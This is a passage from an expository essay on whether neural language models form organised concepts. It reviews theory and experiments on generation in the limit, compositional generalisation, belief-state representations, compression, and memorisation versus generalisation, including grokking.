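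Identification fails for a list that contains the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones, together with the sets "0 and above", "−1 and above", "−2 and above" and so on. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "0 and above". Then the opponent reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the opponent continues upwards forever, and the learner fails to identify that set. If the learner makes them all, the opponent eventually reveals every whole number, but the learner never settles on the set of all whole numbers. Generating valid numbers is still easy, because any whole number larger than those revealed so far is also in the set.

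In the general method, roughly, the learner considers a longer stretch of the list at each step and crosses out every candidate that lacks one of the revealed strings. It keeps a remaining candidate only if that candidate lies inside every earlier one that remains. Each kept candidate therefore lies inside the one before, and the learner takes a new string from the last. After enough examples, the secret language is permanently among those kept, because the revealed strings will have ruled out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain it. From then on, the last kept candidate is either the secret language or a part of it, so the learner's strings are valid.

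A learner can even succeed without remembering the examples. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, let the learner see only the current string and respond with an infinite set of strings. They proved that it can succeed for every countable list, provided the opponent doesn't repeat any string for ever. In the example of the multiples, the learner can respond to whatever number appears with that number's multiples.

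The theorem shows that a system can produce valid new strings without first working out which language it is dealing with. It shows much less about what mechanisms the system needs, because it doesn't limit the learner's computation or the number of examples the learner needs before it stops making mistakes. The learner also starts with a great deal of organised information, since it has a list of candidate languages and a way to check whether any string belongs to any of them.

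### What safety costs in breadth

The learner's caution can make its output very narrow. If the secret set is the multiples of 4 and the learner outputs only multiples of 12, it covers only a third of the set. In some cases the share covered by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method shrinks to zero, according to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

If someone ranks the strings of a language, for example by importance, a learner using a better method can always produce at least half of them in the long run. No method can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings before the learner produces them.

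A learner can cover half of a language overall and still leave enormous gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. For some lists of candidate languages, the best coverage a learner can guarantee under this requirement is zero.

Allowing mistakes can help a learner cover the language. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that a learner generally can't cover the language quickly enough without producing some invalid strings, though these can be rare. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists a higher error rate doesn't improve coverage.

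### Why answering is harder

Chatbot users choose the questions. A system that can always produce some new true sentence might do so by sticking to one safe subject, which would not help a user who asks about another.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages made of the letters a and b. Both contain every string that begins with a. Of the strings that begin with b, one language contains only those of odd length and the other only those of even length. A learner that is free to choose can write strings beginning with a forever without making a mistake. But if the opponent reveals a million strings beginning with a and then asks the learner to complete a string that begins with b, the examples don't show whether the length should be odd or even. The learner will find out eventually, because the opponent has to reveal a string beginning with b at some point, but no fixed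 number of examples guarantees a right answer.

*Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) compares generation with prediction, which here means learning to tell whether a given string belongs to the language. It shows that generation is possible and prediction is not for some lists of languages, while the reverse is true for others.

The success premise is about answering the queries a system receives, so the theorem on generation is not a counterexample to the organisation premise. The theorem does undermine any argument that infers "it must know the rules" directly from "it writes valid new text".

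### Combining parts

Having stored all the parts of an answer doesn't guarantee that a system can combine them.

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, tested this with eight lookup tables that networks could only memorise. Each table turns any string of three binary digits into another, with no pattern to find. If one table turns 000 into 010 and another turns 010 into 101, applying them in that order turns 000 into 101. They trained 50,000 small recurrent networks, an older type, first on the single tables and then on all 64 ordered pairs, holding out two of the eight inputs for each pair.

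Most of the networks learned nearly all the training examples, but only about 2 per cent got more than 80 per cent of the held-out cases right. A network of this kind could solve the task, since another version scored 96 per cent when the researchers directly trained its internal states to track the steps. With ordinary training, the networks usually fitted the examples in some other way.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, obtained better results with sums. Their networks had to add the handwritten digits shown in three images. A network that processed each image separately and then combined the results could add sets of digits it had never seen together. It could also handle new combinations of unusual characters that had each appeared only once in training, as long as it had memorised them. A network that processed all three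 images as one picture did much worse. The successful design kept the images separate from the start, so the researchers had built in some of the organisation that the test required.

In 2025, Hoyeon Chang, Minjoon Seo and colleagues proposed a general limit on pattern matching, which they call the coverage principle. A system that relies on pattern matching can replace one fragment with another only if the training data show that the two give the same results in the same contexts. It can reliably answer a new query only if such replacements connect the query to an example in its training data.

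For example, suppose Ada and Bo both come from Leeds, and the training text gives the same answers about the county and climate of their birthplaces. The pattern matcher can treat the two names as interchangeable in such questions. If it has also seen that the Aire runs through Ada's birthplace, it can give the same answer for Bo. Now suppose the text mentions Cy only once, to say that Leeds City Council runs the town where Cy was born. A reader could work out that Cy's river is also the Aire, but the pattern matcher can't if it has never seen which council runs Ada's or Bo's birthplace.

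Chang and colleagues found that, on small artificial tasks, transformers behaved much as the principle predicts. For two-step tasks, the amount of training data needed grew at least as fast as the square of the number of items, and making the network 20 times larger didn't reduce it. A pattern matcher can therefore answer many new queries, but it needs many training examples to do so.

The best-known argument on the other side is a counting argument from Skill-Mix, a test that Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced in 2023. The test picks several language skills at random, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, together with a topic such as gardening. The model has to write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. With 100 skills and 100 topics, the number of different tasks that combine five skills is

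(100 choose 5) × 100 = 75,287,520 × 100 ≈ 7.5 billion

Even if the training data contained examples of a billion of these combinations, about 87 per cent of randomly chosen tasks would be new. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. Yu and colleagues concluded that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training, and they took this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" description.

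The argument is good evidence against stored combinations of skills but weaker evidence against stitching, in which a system writes one stock clause for each skill and joins the clauses together. Requiring the text to be short and make sense limits stitching but doesn't rule it out. Still, combining the same skill with many others, on many topics, is close to the recombination that Evans required of concepts, and a sceptic has to explain how stitching so often produces coherent text.

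### A dispute about grade

Defenders of the organisation premise can reply that all of these mechanisms share information across inputs. An n-gram model uses the same counts for every text that ends in the same words. The nearest-neighbour system shares stored information among contexts with similar internal states, and the pattern matcher uses information about Ada to answer a query about Bo. Yetman made a similar reply about the letter-pair translator. Of the four grades, all of these systems reach at least shared categories.

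A sceptic can accept this and still deny that these systems have organised concepts, because organised concepts require reusable variables. An n-gram model's categories are groups of texts that end in the same few words, and nothing in the model represents Sam or the relation "older than". The nearest-neighbour system is harder to classify because its categories depend on what the network has learned.

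The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far simple means of answering new queries extend. For the question about Tom, Ann and Raj, a sceptic can add a rule for each order in which the facts might appear, but four people and three facts allow many more orders than three people and two facts. A system that handles them all, with any names, needs to keep track of who is older than whom as it reads. If it can use the same record both to say who is the oldest and to say whether Tom is older than Raj, it has a reusable variable.

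## What accurate prediction requires a system to represent

To answer any question about who is older than whom, a system has to track some differences between texts, such as whether Tom is older than Ann, but can ignore others, such as whether the text mentions this first or last. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on predicting chaotic systems, identifies for any source of symbols the differences that a perfect predictor can't ignore. This is the strongest theoretical case for the organisation premise, because it applies to every perfect predictor, however it works.

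### Pasts with the same future

A history is everything the source has produced so far. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, however long:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2), for every future

A fair coin has one causal state, because past tosses don't change the odds of future ones. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 has two, because what follows depends only on whether the last symbol was 0 or 1.

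Any prediction method groups together the histories for which it makes the same prediction. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, by Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, shows that if a method predicts the whole future as well as possible, its groups can subdivide a causal state but can't mix histories from different causal states. The causal states are therefore the coarsest grouping that predicts this well, and the one that requires the least memory.

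This is a much stricter requirement than producing valid new strings, which a system can do without identifying its source.

### Blocks of even length

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a standard example, the even process. A source repeatedly tosses a fair coin, writing 0 for tails and 11 for heads. The 1s between 0s therefore always come in blocks of even length, as in 0110111100110.

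If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is odd, the source is halfway through a pair and the next symbol must be 1. The process therefore has two causal states, even and odd. A predictor needs only one bit of memory, which it sets to "even" at every 0 and flips at every 1.

A predictor that uses only the last ten symbols can usually count the 1s back to the last 0 and determine whether their number is even or odd. It can't do this when all ten symbols are 1s, which happens about once in 32 symbols. A longer window makes this rarer, but no fixed length is enough because there is no limit on how long a block of 1s can be.

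| Predictor | What it stores | Average loss per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that two thirds of the symbols are 1s | One probability | 0.9183 bits |
| Table of the last 10 symbols | 232 possible windows | 0.6745 bits |
| Table of the last 20 symbols | 28,656 possible windows | 0.6669 bits |
| Tracks even or odd | Two states | 0.6667 bits |

To predict exactly with finite memory, a predictor must track something that no single symbol shows. The table of 20 symbols doesn't track it, yet comes within about 0.0002 bits of perfect prediction. The theorem is about perfect predictors, and language models aren't perfect, so a model's low loss doesn't by itself show that it tracks the causal states.

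The bit that tracks even and odd represents a real feature of the source, but it has only one use and doesn't combine with other representations, so it falls short of organised concepts.

### Beliefs about hidden states

After a single 0, an observer of the even process knows exactly what condition the source is in. With many other sources, the best an observer can do is give each possible condition a probability. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that the system is convinced of anything. After each token, an ideal observer updates it by Bayes' rule:

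new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(token, then state j | state i)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer might start at an unknown point and see two tokens.

| Tokens seen | What the observer can infer | Next token | Token after that |
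|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random digit comes next | 0 or 1, equally likely | Certainly 0 |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, with equal probability | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 in three cases out of four |

The two texts give the same probabilities for the next token but not for the one after it. An observer who forgot the difference between the texts would predict the next token equally well but the following one less well. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward a network for keeping information about later tokens.

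Shai, Marzen and their co-authors tested whether small transformers represent the probabilities of a source's hidden states. They trained one on a source with three hidden states and calculated the ideal probabilities, called a belief state, for every possible input. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. They then fitted a linear formula to estimate the probabilities from the 64 numbers in the network's final internal state. The estimates reproduced the fractal, even for the 80 per cent of inputs left out of the fitting. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

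In that example, the next-token probabilities are enough to work out the belief, so the fractal could reflect only the network's predictions. A second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It avoids this problem because many of the 36 beliefs an observer can have about it share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the ideal beliefs closely matched distances between the network's internal representations of them (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match). Distances between next-token probabilities matched much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

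The theory requires the network to contain the information, but doesn't require that a linear formula be able to read it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this second source perfectly without a linear layout. The linear layout is therefore a finding about what training produces. The experiments also didn't test whether the networks used these representations, as one of Yetman's conditions requires.

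### Separate beliefs and larger models

The same research group later studied sources made of several parts, which is closer to the question of organisation. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream. Each token stood for a combination of five hidden outputs, but the network received only an arbitrary number between 0 and 431.

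A system could predict perfectly either by tracking every combination of the five processes' hidden states, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or by tracking each process separately, which would take only 5 × 2 = 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' internal states, and larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions also tended to track the processes separately. The networks also represented different processes in nearly independent directions.

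The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made it inaccurate to track each part of the source separately. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and expanded only later in training. The theory of perfect prediction can't explain why they started with the smaller arrangement, since it allows either one and would favour the larger when the tokens are noisy. This early preference is evidence that training tends to organise information, at least when the source has simple parts.

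*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to pairs of simple artificial agents that respond to each other's outputs. The paper's transformers kept a separate belief about each agent. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved the prediction about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied. This did not work for every process, and grouping the outputs into broader categories could destroy the separation. The paper also proved that two agents in a feedback loop could have produced any pair of interacting streams, so finding two separate beliefs doesn't prove that two agents exist.

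Other experiments are closer to ordinary language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers hid an eight-state variable in natural-looking text, and the model they trained on that text tracked a noisier version of the ideal belief.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six existing language models without training them further. They gave the models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed, so the models had to infer each source's pattern from the string itself. Linear formulas could recover the ideal beliefs from the models' internal states, with the best R² for each combination of model and source between 0.83 and 0.99. Moving an internal state towards a different belief moved the model's prediction towards the one that belief implied,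 while inserting a random belief did not.

This is some evidence that the models used what they represented, but there are several reasons for caution. The researchers chose sources that the models could predict well. Beliefs were surprisingly easy to recover even when the strings had no long-range structure. Each belief also includes the next-token probabilities, so changing those alone might explain the effect on predictions. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, typically predicted only about as accurately as a predictor that looks back three to five letters. The internal states seem to have contained more information than the models used.

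### What the output can leave out

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a full belief state in the final internal state from which it calculates the probabilities.

The proof uses a source that produces only two sequences, ACA and BCB, equally often. The second token is always C, so a predictor can have exactly the same final state after A as after B. That state can't determine whether the last token will be A or B, but the predictor still gets it right because it can look back at the first letter after reading C. Its loss is 1 bit for the first token and zero for the others, which is the best possible.

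The network as a whole can still read the first letter in the text, but a system that had to discard the text and keep only its final state could not. Shalizi and colleagues also show that a system's states are sufficient to predict the whole future if they give the right probabilities for the next symbol and if each state, together with the next symbol, always determines the following state. The example breaks the second condition because A and B lead to the same state, but when C follows, the system can enter either of two different states.

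Training a network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't require it to represent how those tokens are related if it predicts each one separately. Suppose a source produces DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA equally often, so D means "repeat the next letter" and S means "switch". After either D or S, each of the two remaining letters is equally likely to be A or B. D and S differ only in whether those two letters match, so predicting each letter separately at that point doesn't require distinguishing D from S.

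In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the next token and also to make its next internal state predictable from its current one and the next token. They prove that if a network succeeds perfectly at both tasks, its final state must be a belief state, which ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee.

### A theorem about latent concepts

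None of these results mentions concepts, but Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove one that does. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. If x is the context and c is a combination of values of all the concepts, then under their assumptions

internal state(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x), for every c] + b

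where A is a fixed table of numbers (a matrix) and b is a fixed list. The network's internal state thus approximates a linear transformation of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the concepts. This might explain why researchers can often read features such as sentiment from a network with a linear formula.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Concepts with a limited number of values generate the text, and the context affects the next token only through them.
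- The model gives exactly the right probability to every next token.
- The numbers that represent different tokens at the output vary enough to cover every dimension of the internal state.
- The context and the next token together almost completely determine which combination of concepts produced them.
- For the tokens used in the proof, replacing one with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the context is known.

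Together, the last two assumptions mean that the context must provide nearly all the information needed to identify the concepts. That may be reasonable for the topic of a long article, but much less so for a writer's intentions in a short message.

The theorem also assumes that the source of the text is made of concepts, so it can't show that good prediction requires concepts regardless of the source. It does show that, if its assumptions hold, a system trained only on text can recover information about that source. This counts against the sceptical view that patterns of form can never carry such information.

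Calling the hidden variables "concepts" is a further claim. Shai, Marzen and their co-authors point out that a source with hidden states could have generated any set of token sequences, if it can have infinitely many states. Some of those states might not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

The matrix A may also discard information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, while GPT-3's internal state has 12,288 numbers. The internal state can't preserve the log-probability of every combination unless those log-probabilities depend on one another in a simple way.

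If two models of the usual type give exactly the same probabilities, and their internal states are varied enough, those states must be linear transformations of each other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They build two models that arrange the possible answers differently inside, then make both more and more confident in the right answer. The difference between the models' predictions shrinks towards zero, but their internal arrangements stay as different as before.

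One version of this result applies when every input has a single right answer, as in the table of 10,000 sums. Two models can then both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different internal arrangements. In image-classification experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found trained networks that performed similarly well but had substantially different internal states. In other experiments, wider networks tended to be more alike, so training may make networks more similar than the mathematics requires.

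### Agents with goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that act to achieve goals. People sometimes cite it as proof that capable AI systems must model the world. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities.

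Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made of up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who knows how it would act can work out each transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses an agent's choices between pairs of incompatible goals to estimate the probability p. Each choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough choices together give the estimate. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and at most 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps.

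The argument depends on goals that take many steps to reach. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in the next step, its behaviour may give no information about the transition probabilities. This doesn't mean that next-token predictors lack world models, because a predictor outputs probabilities directly and we don't have to infer them from its choices. But the main theorem doesn't apply to a model in pretraining, because the model isn't steering anything towards a goal. The theorem is more relevant to systems that developers have trained to complete long tasks.

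The original proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond that case. Neither version would prove that an agent has organised concepts. The theorem applies to any rule for choosing actions, including an enormous table that lists an action for every history and goal. The table would contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but no part of it would have to represent the environment separately.

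### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's argument from compression relies on the fact that better predictions allow shorter codes. Encoding 1,000 symbols of the even process takes about 918 bits with a model that uses only the frequency of 1s. It takes about 675 bits with the table of the last ten symbols, and about 667 with a model that tracks whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd.

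A table of every complete history would predict just as well, so its code would also be about 667 bits long. Code length therefore can't distinguish the two, and the table's only disadvantage is its own size.

However, the training loss measures only the length of the encoded text, not the number of weights, which engineers choose in advance. A table also has to be stored only once, so its size per symbol of text becomes negligible if the text is long enough. A model's limited capacity still rules out many tables, but it allows many shortcuts.

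In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, the writer Ted Chiang drew a more sceptical lesson from compression, calling ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web". A JPEG saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and software fills the gaps with a plausible approximation. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does something similar with text, which would explain both its fluency and its fabrications. He accepted that the best way to compress a huge file of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic, but he took GPT-3's mistakes with large numbers as a sign that it had not done so.

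Comparing a language model to a compressor that discards detail is useful, but it doesn't determine what is inside the model. Such a compressor has to treat some differences as unimportant. If it kept a text's content but lost the exact wording, it might need something like concepts, but if it kept only common phrases, it would not.

A more accurate prediction does not always come from a better account of the source of the data. Teoh and their co-authors give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted well where objects would appear in the sky from Earth but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Similarly, a network trained on planetary orbits has since made good forecasts without recovering the right law.

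A model can also have a low average loss while failing the part of a task that most needs organisation. Hu and colleagues trained networks on maps in which several paths lead out from a centre, and the network had to write the path to a given goal. Once the first step is known, every other step follows directly from the one before it. An ordinary transformer learned those easy steps and guessed the first. With five paths, guessing adds only about 2.3 bits to the loss for the whole puzzle, but the network reaches the right goal at most one time in five.

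### Telling cases apart and organising them

Even a perfect predictor needs to distinguish two texts only if they differ in what is likely to follow. Suppose a source writes sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, such as "37 + 45 = 82", and training covers all 10,000. After "37 +", the predictor has to distinguish 37 from the other 99 possible numbers, because the first number affects the answer. But after "37 + 45 =", it can treat the text the same as "40 + 42 =", because both continue with 82.

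The theory requires only those distinctions. It doesn't require the predictor to represent 37 as one more than 36, to keep the tens and units separate, or to use the same representation of 37 when it is the second number. A system that can add might do all of these things, while a table of histories does none of them. The table still makes every necessary distinction, along with many unnecessary ones, since it stores "37 + 45 =" and "40 + 42 =" separately even though both equal 82. In the theorem's terms, it divides causal states into smaller groups without mixing histories from different states.

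*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (2026) notes that computational mechanics also doesn't predict how a trained network will generalise to sequences it hasn't seen. The paper hypothesises that transformers generalise because their architecture leads them to represent similar states in similar ways. If so, a network might organise the 10,000 sums because of how networks learn. Accurate prediction wouldn't require it to, since a table would also predict the sums perfectly.

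## Why networks that could memorise often generalise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels, which is possible only by memorising them. Yet networks of the same kind often do well on new examples, even when they have room to store every training example. They could reach a low training loss without generalising, so the explanation has to involve how networks learn. Researchers have proposed several causes.

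### When the data no longer fit

One proposal is that networks generalise when they run out of room to memorise. Morris and colleagues trained small networks on different amounts of web text, divided into passages of 64 tokens, and measured the loss on held-out passages. This loss rose as the training set approached the network's capacity, then fell quickly once it exceeded that capacity. For example, if a passage takes 250 bits to encode, a network that can hold 25 million bits is full after 100,000 passages. In the experiments, the loss began to fall at roughly that number of passages, depending on the size of the network.

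Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that a network with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them. For example, it might store "on Monday morning" and "on Tuesday morning" as two phrases while it has room, and store one pattern and a list of days when it doesn't.

The timing fits this theory, but a larger training set also contains more evidence about the general pattern. Networks might generalise better from it even if they had enough capacity to memorise it all.

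### Categories before memories

Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that networks start to generalise before they run out of capacity to memorise. One experiment used an artificial language with 250 words in five categories of 50. An N word always follows an M word, a Q word always follows a P word, and words from the fifth category are random filler. Each of the 5,000 possible M–N and P–Q pairs occurred in exactly one string of five words. The researchers kept a fifth of the strings out of training, so a network could predict the held-out pairs only from what it had learned about the categories.

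The researchers also tested the network on words that didn't exist. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They drew a line from the centre of the M words to the centre of the P words and gave the network points along this line as if they were words. After 300 training steps, the largest of the three networks predicted N words after points near the M end and Q words after points near the P end.

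The training set had 8,000 strings and the network processed 64 at each step, so 300 steps were fewer than three passes through the data. The network had roughly 850,000 weights, enough to store about 3 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight. The training strings contain only about 250,000 bits in total, so the categories formed in a network that had plenty of room to memorise them.

Wang and colleagues then continued training to 500,000 steps, about 4,000 passes, and the pattern broke down. It was already weaker by step 76,000, and later even the exact centre of the M words gave N words a very low probability. Across three runs with different random seeds, the pattern became weaker and more fragmented, but after real words in held-out pairs, the network still gave the right category a probability above the 20 per cent expected by chance. Their description of the structure as totally destroyed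 is therefore too strong for the experiment as a whole.

Their experiment with the six-category language shows how this decline depends on the size of the network. Training included half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A, B, C, D and E words. Recording which combinations were included takes about 100,000 bits, one for each possible combination. Late in training, the researchers compared the probabilities that networks gave to training strings and held-out strings. A network that knew only the grammar would give the training string the higher probability about half the time, while one that had memorised the list would always do so.

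| Network | Approximate room at 3.6 bits per weight | How often a training string got the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 7,000 bits | Slightly more than half the time |
| Middle | 100,000 bits | About 88 per cent |
| Largest | 750,000 bits | Nearly always |

All three networks at first improved on both training and held-out strings. The smallest, which had too little capacity to memorise the training strings, kept its ability to generalise from the grammar. The largest, which had more than enough capacity, lost much of that ability. In this experiment, limited capacity seems to have preserved generalisation rather than started it.

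This may also explain the results on web text. Morris and colleagues compared training sets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed training on a single set over time. Morris and colleagues trained networks on random strings for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step, and repeated the experiments with real passages. On that schedule, a network would see each of 100,000 passages about 20,000 times. A network with room to memorise could have generalised early and lost the ability long before training ended.

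The set-ups also differ in that the artificial languages have perfectly regular categories, while web text is full of names and facts that a network can only store one by one.

Researchers could decide between the two accounts by testing networks at many points during training on a small amount of real text. If the held-out loss falls at first and rises later, generalisation came before the network was full. They could also give networks of different sizes the same data. If networks start to generalise because they run out of room, larger ones should start later. But in Wang and colleagues' first experiment, clear categories appeared sooner in larger networks, after about 550 steps in the smallest, 400 in the middle one and 300 in the largest.

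### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises first and generalises much later. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small transformers that got all their training examples right long before they did well on held-out examples. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Modular division, a kind of clock arithmetic, is a standard task for studying it. With the prime number 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again. Here 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. Knowing only one of the two numbers in a division usually gives almost no information about the answer, so a network can't do well using simple statistics.

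*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested whether capacity determines when grokking happens. The researchers trained small transformers on half of all the possible divisions for a prime number and tested them on the other half. For the prime 113, the number of weights needed to memorise the training answers works out as follows:

- There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions, since 0 can't be a divisor.
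- Half of them, 6,328, are in the training data.
- Each answer counts as log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, because the vocabulary has 113 numbers and two other symbols.
- All the answers together take 6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits.
- These networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight when the labels were random, so they need 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 weights.

Networks with more than 55,000 weights had room to memorise the answers. The smallest networks that generalised were slightly below this size, which suggests that they had found something more compact than a list of answers. But somewhat larger networks could also generalise without any delay, so a lack of room to memorise can't be the only reason that networks generalise.

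Networks had to be larger still before every run memorised first and generalised later. For the prime 113, this happened in a network with about 138,000 weights, although the shortest delay between the two in its ten runs was only two passes through the data. A size counted as having no delay if even one of its ten runs generalised at once, so the boundary is less sharp than it seems.

### A race between two learning times

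The study's explanation is that networks memorise and generalise at different speeds. The researchers measured memorisation by counting the passes a network needed to learn random labels with the same total number of bits as the division answers. They measured generalisation by counting the passes until the network got 99 per cent of the held-out divisions right. Generalisation was faster in small networks, so there was no delay, but memorisation was faster in larger ones, which grokked.

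Memorisation and generalisation times both get shorter as networks grow, but memorisation time at first falls much more steeply. If the data would fill half of a network's capacity, the study's formula gives a memorisation time of about 3,100 passes. Doubling the network's size reduces this to about 190 passes, but only roughly halves the generalisation time.

The researchers compared the size at which the two times are equal with the size at which grokking began, for ten primes. Both sizes put the primes in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match), but the first size was typically 48 per cent higher than the second. The two sizes are also not fully independent, because the generalisation times came from the same runs as the delays.

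Predicting something new is a better test of the formulas. In very large networks, the memorisation time levels off while the generalisation time continues to fall. Consistent grokking should therefore happen only within a certain range of network sizes, and for primes above about 168 it shouldn't happen at any size. At 173, 181 and 191, some of the sizes tested still had a delay in all ten runs, but at 193, 197 and 199 none did. The predicted trend was therefore right, but the predicted limit was too low.

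The idea of a race also explains why Wang and colleagues saw the opposite order. Their categories can be seen from which words follow which, so a network can learn them in a few passes through the data. The rule for modular division takes longer to find, so a large network has time to memorise the training examples first.

### Economy of weights

The race explains which solution comes first, but not why a network that already gets every training example right would go on to learn a rule. The best-known answer involves weight decay, a common training technique that slightly shrinks all the weights at every step. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that a generalising solution takes longer to learn than a memorising one but can produce the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it.

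This makes sense because one rule covers every example, while each memorised answer needs some weight of its own. But weight decay doesn't seem to be necessary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* varied its strength for six primes, and for two of them the networks grokked consistently with no weight decay. Those networks still used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without either.

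Wang and colleagues used neither weight decay nor dropout, which may be why their larger networks lost so much of what they had learned about the categories. Repeating their long training runs with weight decay would test this. If the networks then kept what they had learned, the penalty on large weights would be part of why generalisation lasts.

### Variety of tasks

The variety of the training data matters too. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities of moving between them.

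The network reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state. It can store the tables of all the training chains, work out which chain produced the sequence and look up the probabilities. Or it can count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. If the current state is 4, and the states after earlier 4s were 7, 7 and 2, the network gives 7 a probability of about two thirds. Only the counting method works for a chain that was not in the training data.

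A transformer can count this way with two layers. The first layer copies each state into the next position. The second finds the positions that contain a copy of the current state and averages those positions' own states.

Which method the network learned depended on how many different chains were in the training data.

| Number of chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorised the chains |
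| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned to count, but memorised the chains if training continued long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | It learned to count and continued to do so |

The upper threshold is an estimate. As the number of chains increased, the network took longer to switch to memorising, and Gibson and colleagues calculated the number of chains at which that time would become infinite.

They found that the lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns to count compared with how quickly it memorises. When they slowed the development of the counting method without changing the network's size, the network needed about twice as many chains to generalise. When they made memorisation easier by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. At 94 chains, they trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some learned to count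 early, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the network's prediction is a mixture of two methods:

prediction = θ × prediction of method A + (1 − θ) × prediction of method B

If method A currently predicts better, training increases θ. Method B then has less influence on the prediction, so training improves it more slowly. A small early advantage can therefore decide which method the network learns, even if the other would have been better in the end.

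The upper threshold seems to depend on the network's capacity, since the network could no longer store the chains reliably. This matches Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the network with too little capacity to memorise generalised early and kept generalising.

Even when the network in these experiments memorised the chains, it developed an internal state that identified which chain it was reading. When the researchers replaced this state with one from a sequence produced by a different chain, the network's predictions switched to that chain's table. The network was therefore using a representation of a feature of its data, even though it couldn't handle new chains.

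### When a lack of room prevents learning

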